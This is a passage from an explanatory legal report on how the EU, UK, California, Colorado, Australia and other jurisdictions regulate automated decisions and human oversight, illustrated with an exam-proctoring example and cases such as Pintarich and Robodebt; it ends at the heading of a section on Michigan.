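The certification body does not organise paid work, so the directive does not apply to it. But the rule on suspensions is a useful model for any organisation whose decisions can stop people from earning a living.

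### The AI Act: oversight by design

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) regulates human involvement through rules on how AI systems are designed and used. Its main duties apply to high-risk systems, many of which Annex III lists by purpose, such as recruitment and access to essential services.

| Article | Who is responsible | What it requires for Annex III systems | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
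| 14 | The provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name | A design that allows people to oversee the system effectively while it is in use | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | The deployer, which uses the system | Competent overseers, monitoring, records and notice to the people affected | 2 December 2027 |
| 86 | The deployer | An explanation to a person whom a decision seriously affects | Disputable before 2 December 2027 |

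Under Article 14, the overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. For exam software, this might mean showing the approver the relevant clips and the model's error rate next to the score. Article 14 does not require anyone to approve individual results, except in remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match. A system can therefore comply with Article 14 and still make solely automated decisions, which remain subject to Article 22 of the GDPR.

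Article 26 sets duties for the deployer, covering what the provider cannot design into the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them in that work. It must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and keep the automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months. It must also tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. If the certification body gave its approver excellent software but only 40 seconds per case, it would probably have failed in its duties even if the provider had met its own.

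Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on the system's output, have a legal or similarly significant effect and, in the person's view, harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not have to be solely automated, so a candidate could ask for an explanation even after a full hearing if the panel based its finding on the score. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so it mainly fills the gap that the GDPR leaves for decisions with meaningful human involvement.

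Annex III includes software that detects prohibited behaviour by students during tests, in the context of or within educational and vocational training institutions. The certification body's software closely fits this description, but a body that only examines people might argue that it is not such an institution. It could not rely on the act's exemption for minor preparatory tasks, because that exemption excludes systems that profile people.

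These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The EU adopted this part of the package on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

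It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. The delay concerns the chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 86 is outside that chapter. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in the delayed chapter. An organisation that receives a request under Article 86 before December 2027 could therefore argue that the right has no practical effect yet. Systems already on the market when the main duties begin will generally be subject to them only after a significant change in design, although public authorities have a separate deadline.

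### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In the Digital Omnibus, the Commission also proposed replacing Article 22's general ban with a list of circumstances in which solely automated decisions are allowed. *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a position paper from AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, described this as a move away from the ban that would make such decisions easier.

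The exceptions would have stayed much the same, but under the contract exception an organisation could have treated an automated decision as necessary even if a human could have taken it. This would have removed the main obstacle for the certification body, which now has to explain why its staff cannot judge flagged exams.

National governments resisted the change. By February 2026 the Council, where those governments negotiate, had left it out of a first draft, as the German news site netzpolitik.org reported in *Datenschutz-Reform*. The digital rights network EDRi welcomed the omission in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

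However, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft of 21 May, kept part of the idea in a recital on the contract exception. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before a law's binding articles. Under this one, an organisation would not be barred from automating a decision merely because a human could also take it, but it should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. A recital cannot override Article 22, but courts use recitals to interpret unclear words such as "necessary". A presidency note of 11 June, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), recorded no further change to this recital and did not list Article 22 among the planned GDPR amendments.

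The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). Neither that law firm's summary nor the one by the Society for Computers & Law mentions a change to Article 22. Negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position, so the current Article 22 remains in force and the recital has no legal effect.

A smaller proposal in the May draft is also relevant to professional bodies. It would relieve associations and sports clubs of some duties to inform people when these organisations use personal data only to manage memberships, communicate with members and organise activities. Scoring candidates for cheating goes well beyond those purposes, and the exemption would not cover processing likely to create a high risk.

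Data protection authorities plan to enforce the existing rules through a coordinated action on recruitment in 2027. National authorities will investigate in parallel and compare their findings. Employers who let software reject applicants will have to show which exception they rely on, or what their recruiters actually do before a rejection goes out.

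## What must organisations do in the UK, the United States and Australia?

Outside the EU, most of the newer laws allow software to make significant decisions but regulate what the organisation does before and after them. The UK shared the EU's prohibition until February 2026, when it began allowing these decisions under certain conditions. California and Colorado give people rights to notice, an explanation and some form of human review. Australia's national rule requires only disclosure.

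### The UK: permission with four safeguards

Before 5 February 2026, a UK organisation could leave a significant decision to software only under the same exceptions as an EU one. Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR removed that requirement for most personal data. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, calls this a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The change is not retroactive, so the old Article 22 still governs a penalty that the certification body issued on 4 February.

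An organisation still needs a lawful basis, meaning one of the general grounds on which the UK GDPR permits the use of personal data. *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026) explains that any of these grounds is now acceptable except "recognised legitimate interest". That ground covers a short statutory list of purposes, such as preventing crime, for which an organisation does not have to weigh its own interests against the person's.

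In the EU, the certification body would have to argue that automated penalties are necessary for its contracts with candidates, and it would probably lose that argument. In the UK, it could rely on its ordinary legitimate interest in honest exams, provided that the candidates' interests do not outweigh it.

In return, Article 22C requires the organisation to have measures that:

- provide the person with information about the decision;
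- enable them to make representations about it;
- enable them to obtain human intervention;
- enable them to contest it.

The last three duties depend on the person doing something, but the duty to provide information does not appear to. According to Leiu's account of the ICO's draft guidance, a general privacy notice does not meet this duty. The person needs information about the actual outcome and the factors behind it to decide whether to ask for a review.

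The certification body already lets candidates appeal, which goes some way towards the other three safeguards. The weak point is the penalty letter. If it tells candidates only that the software detected irregularities, they will not know what evidence to send, such as a doctor's note or a floor plan. The appeal must also offer a real chance of a different result. An appeal officer who only confirmed that the score was above 80 would have intervened in some sense, but the candidate would have had little opportunity to contest the decision.

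These rights apply only to solely automated decisions, so an organisation that wrongly believes its reviewers are meaningfully involved will probably fail to offer them. The certification body's main mistake in the UK would be to treat the 40-second approval as a human decision and tell candidates nothing about the software, whereas in the EU it would be to let the software decide when no exception applies.

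With Parliament's approval, ministers can add to the safeguards, specify how and when organisations must provide them, or rule that a particular measure is inadequate. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, they cannot use this power to amend Article 22C itself. A minister could therefore set a two-week deadline for human intervention but could not abolish the right to it. Article 22C does not suspend the decision during a review.

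The police and other law enforcement bodies have parallel rules, which came fully into force on the same day, according to the annotated statute, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018). They can withhold the safeguards if, for example, telling a suspect about a decision would prejudice an investigation. If they do, they must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This review does not depend on a request, which makes sense because people cannot ask for a review of a decision they do not know about.

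### Tighter rules for sensitive data

Article 22B still prohibits organisations from automating significant decisions based even partly on sensitive data, unless they meet one of two conditions.

An organisation can obtain explicit consent, but it must then base the decision entirely on data that the person has consented to. If a certification body's software used a candidate's health record together with an invigilator's notes, consent for the health record alone would not be enough.

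Alternatively, the decision must be necessary for a contract with the person, or required or authorised by law, and the organisation must also satisfy the UK GDPR's separate condition for processing that serves a substantial public interest. Preventing cheating in exams for surgeons might meet that condition more easily than preventing it in exams for wine tasters, but either exam body would need a specific legal ground, not just an assertion that its work is valuable.

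If neither condition applies, a person must be meaningfully involved before the decision is made. The certification body would breach this requirement if its facial recognition system voided an exam automatically because the faces did not match. It could avoid this by having a member of staff compare the two faces first.

### Draft guidance and a code still to come

The ICO has not yet settled how it will interpret these rules. In August, Arnold & Porter still expected final guidance that summer (*The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code*, 2026), but the ICO's own timetable, *Technology*, gave winter 2026. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

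The March 2026 draft guidance may change, but it is a better guide for organisations than the previous guidance, which explains the law as it stood before February. The previous guidance remains available until the new version is final, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

Since 12 May 2026, regulations have required the ICO to prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, including a part on children's data. Arnold & Porter expect it to take effect in 2027. The code will carry more weight than guidance because courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases and the ICO will have to consider it when enforcing the law. From 8 October to 20 November 2026, the ICO ran a call for evidence on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence. A&O Shearman's *ICO Launches Call For Evidence On Agentic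 AI* (2026) reports that the answers will feed into the code.

A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). It has the same powers and still uses the initials ICO.

Those powers include fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Arnold & Porter note that the rules can apply to organisations with no UK presence if they offer AI-enabled services to people there. An American certification body that sells online exams to British candidates could therefore owe those candidates all four safeguards. An organisation remains responsible even if it buys the software from a supplier.

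### California: notice, access and a way out

California's rules differ in placing much of the protection before the decision. From 1 January 2027, a business that uses automated decision-making technology for a significant decision must first notify people about the technology and their rights to opt out and to obtain access, according to the law firm Taft's *Reminder* (2026). "Access", which Taft suggests would be better called "transparency", means a plain-language explanation of the technology's purpose, its logic and how the business used the output to make the decision.

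The right to opt out has no equivalent in the UK's Article 22C. A person who opts out tells the business not to use the technology for the decision about them, so the business needs another way to decide. If the certification body falls under the rules and a candidate opts out before the exam, the body could ask a human invigilator to watch instead. This would cost more, but the candidate would still be supervised.

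A business does not have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a qualified human reviewer who has the power to reverse the decision. Many businesses will probably prefer to offer an appeal, because usually only people who are unhappy with the result will use it, whereas an opt-out requires a second process for anyone who asks. But a candidate who appeals may already have lost the credential, whereas opting out would have prevented a machine-drafted penalty in the first place.

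Narrower exceptions, each with its own conditions, cover some decisions on admission, hiring and the management of workers. For admission and hiring, the technology must work for the business's purpose and not unlawfully discriminate. A summary in the National Law Review also lists an exception for technology used exclusively to detect security incidents, prevent fraud or ensure physical safety, which Taft's summary does not include. A certification body that regards cheating as fraud should check the text of the regulations before relying on that exception.

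A business can avoid all of these duties by having a qualified person make the decision. If it uses the technology to make the decision, it must provide the notice and the explanation, whether it offers an opt-out or an appeal.

Separate duties to assess the risks of such technology are already in effect. The California Consumer Privacy Act sets administrative fines of up to $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if the violation is intentional, before adjustments for inflation. These fines are small compared with the British maximum, but they can add up if the regulator counts each affected person as a separate violation.

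### Colorado: an explanation within 30 days

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. The law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact every year. Its replacement, SB 26-189, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, drops all three requirements (Jones Walker, *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone*, 2026). It focuses instead on what organisations tell people and what people can do about a bad result.

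A deployer, the organisation that uses the software, has to give notice before the software materially influences a decision. A prominent public notice near the point of interaction is enough. If the result is adverse, the deployer has 30 days to send the person:

- a plain-language description of the decision and of the software's role in it;
- a simple way to find out more, including the software's name, its developer and the kinds and sources of personal data it used;
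- an explanation of the person's rights, and how to use them.

The deployer may withhold trade secrets but must tell the person that it has done so. It must also keep records for at least three years. Developers must give deployers documentation on the software's intended uses, its known limitations and how to review its output. A certification body that rents its exam software would need this documentation to train reviewers.

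Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a person who receives an adverse result can ask the deployer how to correct inaccurate personal data, but this does not include opinions, predictions or scores. A candidate could point out that the software had matched the recording to the wrong person and ask the certification body to reconsider, but could not demand that it change the score from 83 to 60.

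Colorado's right to human review is more demanding than the British right to "human intervention", which the UK act does not define. Colorado's reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and the training to review it, and must consider any relevant primary evidence available. They must also have enough information to understand the main factors behind the output, and must not "default to the system output". In a cheating case, the primary evidence is the recording, so even a senior reviewer who read only the software's summary would not meet this standard.

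But a deployer owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The state's Department of Law adopted rules on 19 November 2026 that list factors for deciding what is reasonable, including the potential harm to the person, the cost of a review, its technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff. A company that refuses a review must justify this with specific evidence, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The certification body would find this difficult, because watching the flagged minutes of a recording costs little compared with the loss of a career. A company that rejects 50,000 job applicants a month has a better argument about cost, although each applicant may have just as much at stake.

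The 6 October interim draft of the rules would also have presumed that software materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its score or recommendation and the decision matched it. The organisation could rebut the presumption by showing otherwise. The National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) explains that this would apply to a tool that scores candidates for promotion, even if the manager also interviewed everyone. The presumption would often apply at first even to a panel that held a full hearing with the score in its file. The draft would also have required organisations to pause an adverse outcome, where possible, while they corrected the data.

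The act generally exempts healthcare organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. According to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), the department also interprets the act as not binding state and local governments, even though it covers public benefits. The act also helps professional bodies, because it covers only employment opportunities that create, or may create, an employer-employee relationship.

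### Who can enforce Colorado's act, and when

Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. A breach counts as a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, which allows civil penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give the organisation 60 days to fix any breach that can be fixed, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The act gives individuals no new right to sue, but someone who suspects discrimination can still sue under existing law.

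For now, the attorney general cannot act either. The AI company xAI challenged Colorado's original law in federal court, and the US Department of Justice joined the case in April 2026. On 27 April the court approved an agreement between the parties that stops the attorney general from starting investigations or other enforcement under either the original law or its replacement. The restriction lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the act while the case continues.

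xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to make that request, which gives it until 17 December 2026. It may decide not to. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) cautions that "there is no guarantee that xAI will file", and advises businesses to keep preparing.

Lawyers describe the effect of the order slightly differently. Moore & Van Allen write that the attorney general cannot enforce the act until the 14 days have passed. According to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions: State Requirements And Federal Challenges* (2026), the order bars enforcement for violations that occur before then. On the second reading, the attorney general might never be able to take action against an organisation for ignoring the act in January, whatever the court later decided. On either reading, the order does not invalidate the act, and the duties still begin on 1 January.

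Even once enforcement is possible, it may start gently. Attorney General Phil Weiser has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that such a statement does not bind future decisions or define "egregious". The Chamber asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties, and for an analysis of compliance costs. It has an obvious interest in delay, but it is right that the promise is not binding. Weiser's last term ends in January 2027, so a successor will decide whether to keep the promise.

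The Colorado case is part of a wider federal campaign. In December 2025, Executive Order 14365 required the Justice Department to set up a task force to litigate over AI laws. In a proposed policy statement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) argues that some state restrictions affecting the accuracy of AI output may conflict with the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. The comment period closed on 31 July, and the statement was still a proposal in mid-October. Neither document repeals a state law, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling, so a business in California should not expect the federal campaign to remove its January deadline.

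### Australia: a few lines in the privacy policy

Australia's national rule is the lightest of the group. It applies to federal agencies, to organisations with an annual turnover above A$3 million and to some smaller ones. From 10 December 2026, if software uses personal information to make a significant decision or contributes enough to one, the organisation's privacy policy must disclose this. Australian Privacy Principle (APP) 1.7 sets out when the duty arises, and APP 1.8 lists what the policy has to contain:

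- the kinds of personal information the software uses;
- the kinds of decisions that software makes alone;
- the kinds of decisions to which software contributes substantially and directly.

Under APP 1.9, a refusal or failure to decide counts as a decision, so an organisation cannot avoid the duty by letting software leave an application unanswered.

The certification body could comply with a short paragraph explaining that it uses video, keystrokes and response times, that software alone clears most exams, and that software drafts penalties for staff to approve. A candidate could read this before booking the exam, but it would contain nothing about their own score, and the body would not have to notify them when the software flagged them.

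The OAIC acknowledges that the rule does not give people a right to request information about a decision or to contest it. They have to rely on other sources of such rights, such as discrimination law, administrative law or the insurance industry's code of practice, and how much these help depends on the case. Someone refused a government benefit can often go to a tribunal, but a candidate penalised by a private certification body may have only the body's own appeal process and whatever the contract allows.

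Organisations may also fail to disclose that they use automated decisions. In October 2025 the regulator examined the websites of 23 federal agencies with legal authority to use them. Four agencies (17%) disclosed such use in the information they publish under freedom of information law, and another two were probably using automated decisions without disclosing it there. The regulator could not tell whether the remaining 17 agencies used them at all. The figures therefore do not prove that most agencies were hiding something, but they do show that outsiders could learn little about agencies' use of automated decisions before the new rule.

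Australia's penalties for a poor privacy policy are modest. In December 2024, the country introduced a lower tier of civil penalties for such administrative failings, with a maximum then of about A$330,000 for a company. This tier probably covers failures to make the new disclosures, since they form part of the policy. Penalties of A$50 million or more are for serious interferences with privacy, and an organisation is unlikely to incur one just for omitting a disclosure.

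### Western Australia, Quebec and South Africa

Western Australia went further than the national government. Since 1 July 2026, its Privacy and Responsible Information Sharing Act has required the state's public bodies to notify people when they use automated processing of personal information to make significant decisions about them. These bodies must also explain how the process works if someone asks, and let people request human intervention. The act does not generally cover private companies. A nurse in Perth could therefore have a stronger right to human review of a state agency's decision than of a private certification body's, even if both used the same software.

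Short provisions in Quebec and South Africa offer more than disclosure. Section 12.1 of Quebec's private-sector privacy act, in force since September 2023, covers any decision based exclusively on automated processing of personal information, whether or not its effects are serious. The business must tell the person by the time it announces the decision and, on request, give the reasons and main factors behind it. It must also let the person put their case to an employee who can review the decision. Administrative penalties can reach C$10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Section 71 of South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act is closer to the European model. It prohibits decisions with legal or substantial effects that are based solely on an automated profile, with exceptions for some contracts and for decisions governed by a law or code of conduct. An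 organisation that relies on protective measures under the contract exception must let the person make representations and explain enough of the underlying logic for them to do so. The section does not expressly require a human to consider those representations. Administrative fines under the act can reach 10 million rand.

### Approval, review or disclosure?

Most of these laws do not require an organisation to have a human approve decisions in advance. The UK and California encourage it by exempting organisations that do so from the duties on automated decisions, while Colorado and Australia offer less of an incentive.

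| Law | Must a human approve beforehand? | Must a human review on request? | Is disclosure enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, most personal data | No | Yes | No |
| UK, sensitive data | Yes, unless a condition in Article 22B applies | Yes, if the decision is automated under one of those conditions | No |
| California, from 1 January 2027 | No | Yes, if the business relies on an appeal instead of an opt-out | Only under narrow exceptions, such as some hiring decisions |
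| Colorado, from 1 January 2027 | No | Yes, where commercially reasonable | No; people can also correct their data |
| Australia, from 10 December 2026 | No | No | Yes, in the privacy policy |
| Western Australia, public bodies | No | Yes | No |
| Quebec, private sector | No | Yes; the person can put their case to someone able to review the decision | No |
| South Africa | Yes, unless an exception applies | Not expressly | No |

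## May a public authority let a computer decide?

A public authority has only the powers the law gives it, so it needs more than a lawful basis for using personal data before it lets software decide a case. A court reviewing the decision may ask whether a statute allowed a computer to decide, whether officials gave up a discretion they were supposed to use, whether the authority gave adequate reasons, and whether it heard the person affected.

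Suppose the certification body were a public board that licensed nurses and used the same exam software. If only the board's registrar had the legal power to revoke a licence, a revocation by software could be invalid even if the nurse had cheated. A private body gets its powers mainly from its own rules and contracts with members, so its duties have a different source.

### Does a statute authorise the computer?

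Most statutes give a power to an office-holder, such as a minister or a commissioner, who may let staff use it. Parliaments wrote many of these statutes with only people in mind, so the text rarely makes clear whether software may use the power too.

The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which helps Australian federal agencies prepare new bills, assumes that a system needs express legislative authority to make a decision itself under legislation. An agency might not need that authority if its software only summarises files or recommends outcomes, but it still has to act legally, fairly, rationally and transparently. The note is guidance for drafters, and a court could take a different view.

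Where parliament authorises a computer to decide, the statute usually treats the output as the decision of a named office-holder, such as the head of the department. If the nursing board's software wrongly revoked a licence, the nurse would challenge the registrar's decision, and the registrar could not blame the software. Some statutes also let an official replace a wrong output with a new decision. The drafters then have to settle whether the person affected can appeal against the new decision.

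By 2024, Australian federal acts contained 46 provisions that let a computer make decisions, according to Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission from the Human Technology Institute in Sydney. They complain that parliament added these provisions one at a time, often with no safeguards. Such a provision establishes which official is responsible for a decision, but that official may never have seen the case.

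### Does a decision need a human mind?

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia ruled on a dispute over a computer-generated letter. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office A$1,156,787.72, of which about A$335,000 was interest. In November 2014 his accountant asked the office to waive the interest. The officer handling the request spoke to Pintarich, then entered some details into a template for bulk letters and did not read the letter before it went out.

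The letter, dated 8 December 2014, said the tax office would accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and described this "payout figure" as including interest. That was about A$318,000 less than Pintarich owed. Relying on the letter, he borrowed from his bank and paid on time. But the officer had meant only to give him time to pay the tax while the office considered the interest. The tax office later said it had sent the letter in error, and in May 2016 it waived only part of the interest.

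Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power in December 2014 to waive interest and could not decide again. All three appeal judges agreed that the letter naturally meant that the lump sum would settle the whole debt, but Pintarich lost by two to one on 25 May 2018.

The majority held that a decision to waive interest needed both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward act expressing it. The letter was an outward act, but the officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, so there was no decision. The majority accepted that people might see this as unfair, but thought such a mismatch between act and conclusion was unlikely to arise often. They also accepted that their general description of a decision might not fit every legal issue.

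Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought the law had to recognise that officials now make decisions with little or no human thought. He would have asked whether the officer was following the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Pintarich's letter met both tests. He compared it to a dictated letter that a typist gets wrong and the official signs without checking. The official could not disown that letter by explaining what they had meant. He also doubted that such cases would stay rare, given how much agencies now rely on automation.

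On 17 October 2018, the High Court refused to hear a further appeal because it had too little prospect of success (The Tax Institute, 2018), so the majority's view stands.

Kerr's approach better protects people who rely on official letters. Under the majority's test, an authority can go back on a favourable letter if it proves that nobody reached the conclusion in it. The same reasoning could hurt someone with an unfavourable letter, because they may have to show that a decision exists before a court will set it aside. A statute that treats the computer's output as an official's decision avoids this problem, but only for the decisions it covers. Such a statute might not have helped Pintarich, since the tax office used the template to write letters and had not set up a program to waive interest.

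The majority's test is also a poor measure of human involvement. An approver who spends 40 seconds on a drafted penalty and agrees with it has probably reached a conclusion, so there is a decision under the test, even if the review was only token.

### Has an official given up a discretion?

Legislation gives officials discretion when it lets them choose between outcomes or weigh up the circumstances of a case. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making Better Practice Guide* (2025) lists typical signs of discretion, such as the phrase "the Secretary may" or a test of whether someone is a "fit and proper person". A court can set aside a decision if the official applied a fixed policy without considering whether the case called for an exception, which administrative lawyers call fettering the discretion.

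Software can easily cause this error. Suppose a nursing board "may" by law revoke a licence for exam misconduct, but the software revokes every licence when the score is above 80. It would revoke the licence of a nurse whose sign-language interpreter appeared on camera, although a registrar might well have made an exception.

The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about Australian federal agencies, updated the guide in March 2025 with the privacy regulator and the Attorney-General's Department. The guide cites advice from 2004 that systems that make decisions are generally suitable only where there is no discretion. Australian courts have not clearly settled whether a person must exercise every discretion, so the Ombudsman advises agencies to get independent external legal advice before automating one. Software can still help an official exercise discretion, for example by listing the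 factors to consider and requiring written reasons.

Germany has written similar caution into law. Since 1 January 2017, section 35a of its federal Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. An authority has discretion when it can choose what to do once the legal conditions are met, and a margin of judgement when courts leave it part of the assessment of whether they are met, as in exam marking. A German nursing board could automate a fee set by a fixed table, but it could not use section 35a to automate a choice between a warning and a revocation.

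The German act also requires an authority that uses automation to consider relevant facts that the person supplies but the automated process would miss. Under a separate rule for tax authorities, a taxpayer who explains something unusual in a free-text field on the return gives the office a reason to have an official handle it.

*Improving welfare system efficiency* (New Zealand Government, 2026) describes a similar limit for welfare decisions. New Zealand's Parliament passed a bill in May 2026 that widens the use of automation, and the minister promised to use it only for straightforward decisions that involve no discretion.

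Australia has since moved the other way in its National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with disabilities. The bill that the government introduced in 2026 would have let the scheme's chief executive automate actions that involve a discretion, an evaluative judgement or a state of mind. Brennan and colleagues knew of no precedent for this in Australian law. They wanted a ban on automating such judgements unless they clearly benefit the person. The government argued that automation would help the scheme provide efficient and timely services.

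In July the bill still allowed computers to make "evaluative determinations", according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reports that the bill became law on 20 August 2026. The power probably survived, because the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's summary of the Senate's amendments, *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), lists no change to it.

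An authority can also fail to exercise a discretion because nobody has updated its software. After the law in Australia changed to let officials choose whether to cancel jobseekers' payments, a welfare system went on cancelling them automatically without considering people's circumstances. The Ombudsman reported in August 2025 that these cancellations were unlawful, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *AUSTRALIA*.

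In Australian aged care, human assessors collect information about each older person, but the Integrated Assessment Tool sets the level of funding. iTnews reported in July 2026 that assessors could not override the tool, even when someone whose health had worsened received a lower classification. The department had received 834 requests for internal review since November 2025, though some of the disputed results may have been correct. The Senate has passed a bill to make the tool support professional judgement instead of replacing it, but the lower house had not passed the bill by July.

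### Can the authority give reasons?

A useful statement of reasons sets out what the authority decided, which facts it relied on, what power it used and how people can appeal. The Commonwealth Ombudsman expects it to be in plain English and does not accept a printout of the outcome. Long calculations can stay out of the letter, but the agency should keep them in an audit trail and provide them on request. If the nursing board's supplier refused to disclose why a nurse scored 83, the board could not meet this standard, even if the score was accurate.

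The French Constitutional Council treated explanation as a condition of automation in decision no. 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018. It reviewed a law that let public authorities base decisions about individuals solely on an algorithm, which the 1978 act had restricted. The Council upheld the law because it came with limits:

- The authority must tell the person that it used an algorithm and, on request, explain the algorithm's main features. If it cannot explain these without revealing a legally protected secret, it may not rely on the algorithm alone.
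- The person must be able to appeal to the authority, which may not decide the appeal solely by algorithm.
- The algorithm may not process sensitive data.

The authority must also control the software well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it processed their case. The Council concluded that an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval may not be the sole basis of a decision. An authority could still use machine learning if it trained and tested a model and then kept it unchanged, provided that staff could explain each result, which is difficult with a complex model.

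Germany's general rule depends on the kind of decision, so it bars automating discretionary decisions even if the software is perfectly transparent. The French ruling depends more on the software and on what happens after the decision. The Council allowed an algorithm to assess a person's situation, as long as the authority had set the rules and criteria in advance. Neither rule stops an official from using software as an aid, but the official must then make the decision.

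In Houston, Texas, a school district could not explain the scores it used to dismiss teachers. Software from the company SAS compared pupils' test results with their expected progress to estimate how much each teacher had contributed. SAS kept the method secret, and the district did not check the scores itself. An expert for the teachers could not reproduce the scores from the information SAS provided.

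The teachers' union sued, and on 4 May 2017 a federal court let its claim about procedural fairness go to trial. Under the US Constitution, a public employer must give due process before taking away a job in which the employee has a protected interest. The court reasoned that teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores, and that an error in the data or the code could cost them their jobs. SAS could keep its trade secrets, but the district might then have to stop using the scores for dismissals.

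The court rejected the union's broader argument that the system was too irrational to be constitutional. The parties settled before trial in October 2017, and the district agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers while the teachers could not verify them. The case is therefore a strong warning to public employers, but not a final ruling that secret scores are unlawful.

### Robodebt: how averaging created false debts

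Procedural fairness also requires an authority to tell people the case against them and to consider their answer, normally before it acts. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, failed to do this properly, and its method of calculating debts had no legal basis.

Welfare recipients reported their income every fortnight, and their payment depended on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office held only annual figures from employers. Robodebt compared the two and asked people to explain any discrepancy. If they did not reply or could not produce old payslips, the software divided the annual income evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

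Suppose someone earned A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year. Their annual income was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. For simplicity, assume the full benefit was A$600 and fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

| Per fortnight | While working | While out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
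| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit correctly paid | A$0 | A$600 |
| Benefit due according to the average | No claim | A$150 |
| False overpayment | None | A$450 |

The false overpayment comes to A$5,850 over 13 fortnights, although this person reported every dollar correctly and owed nothing. Averaging works only if income is steady, which is rare among people who claim benefits for part of a year.

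The method was a fixed rule and needed no AI. Its legal flaw was that an annual average does not show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. In November 2019 the government accepted this in a case brought by Deanna Amato, and the Federal Court declared her debt invalid. The letters inviting people to respond did not give them a fair hearing, because the government expected them to disprove a debt it had not established, using records that were often years old. Staff had previously done more of this checking themselves, including by contacting employers.

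When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in June 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against some 433,000 people. The government had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt scheme reported on 7 July 2023. Commissioner Catherine Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the legislation. Her 57 recommendations included a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, with a clear path to review and plain-language explanations. She also recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

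The 2021 settlement included A$112 million in compensation, on top of refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the Federal Court's approval, after new evidence emerged about what officials knew.

Parliament applied part of the lesson to debts under the NDIS in August 2026. The agency that runs the scheme must now tell people that they have a debt and why. Participants get 28 days to respond and service providers get 14, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing. The agency must then say whether it will recover the debt and explain how it decided. People who have not kept records in the required format can offer other evidence. This would have helped many Robodebt recipients if someone had considered their answers.

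### Michigan: accusations of fraud by software

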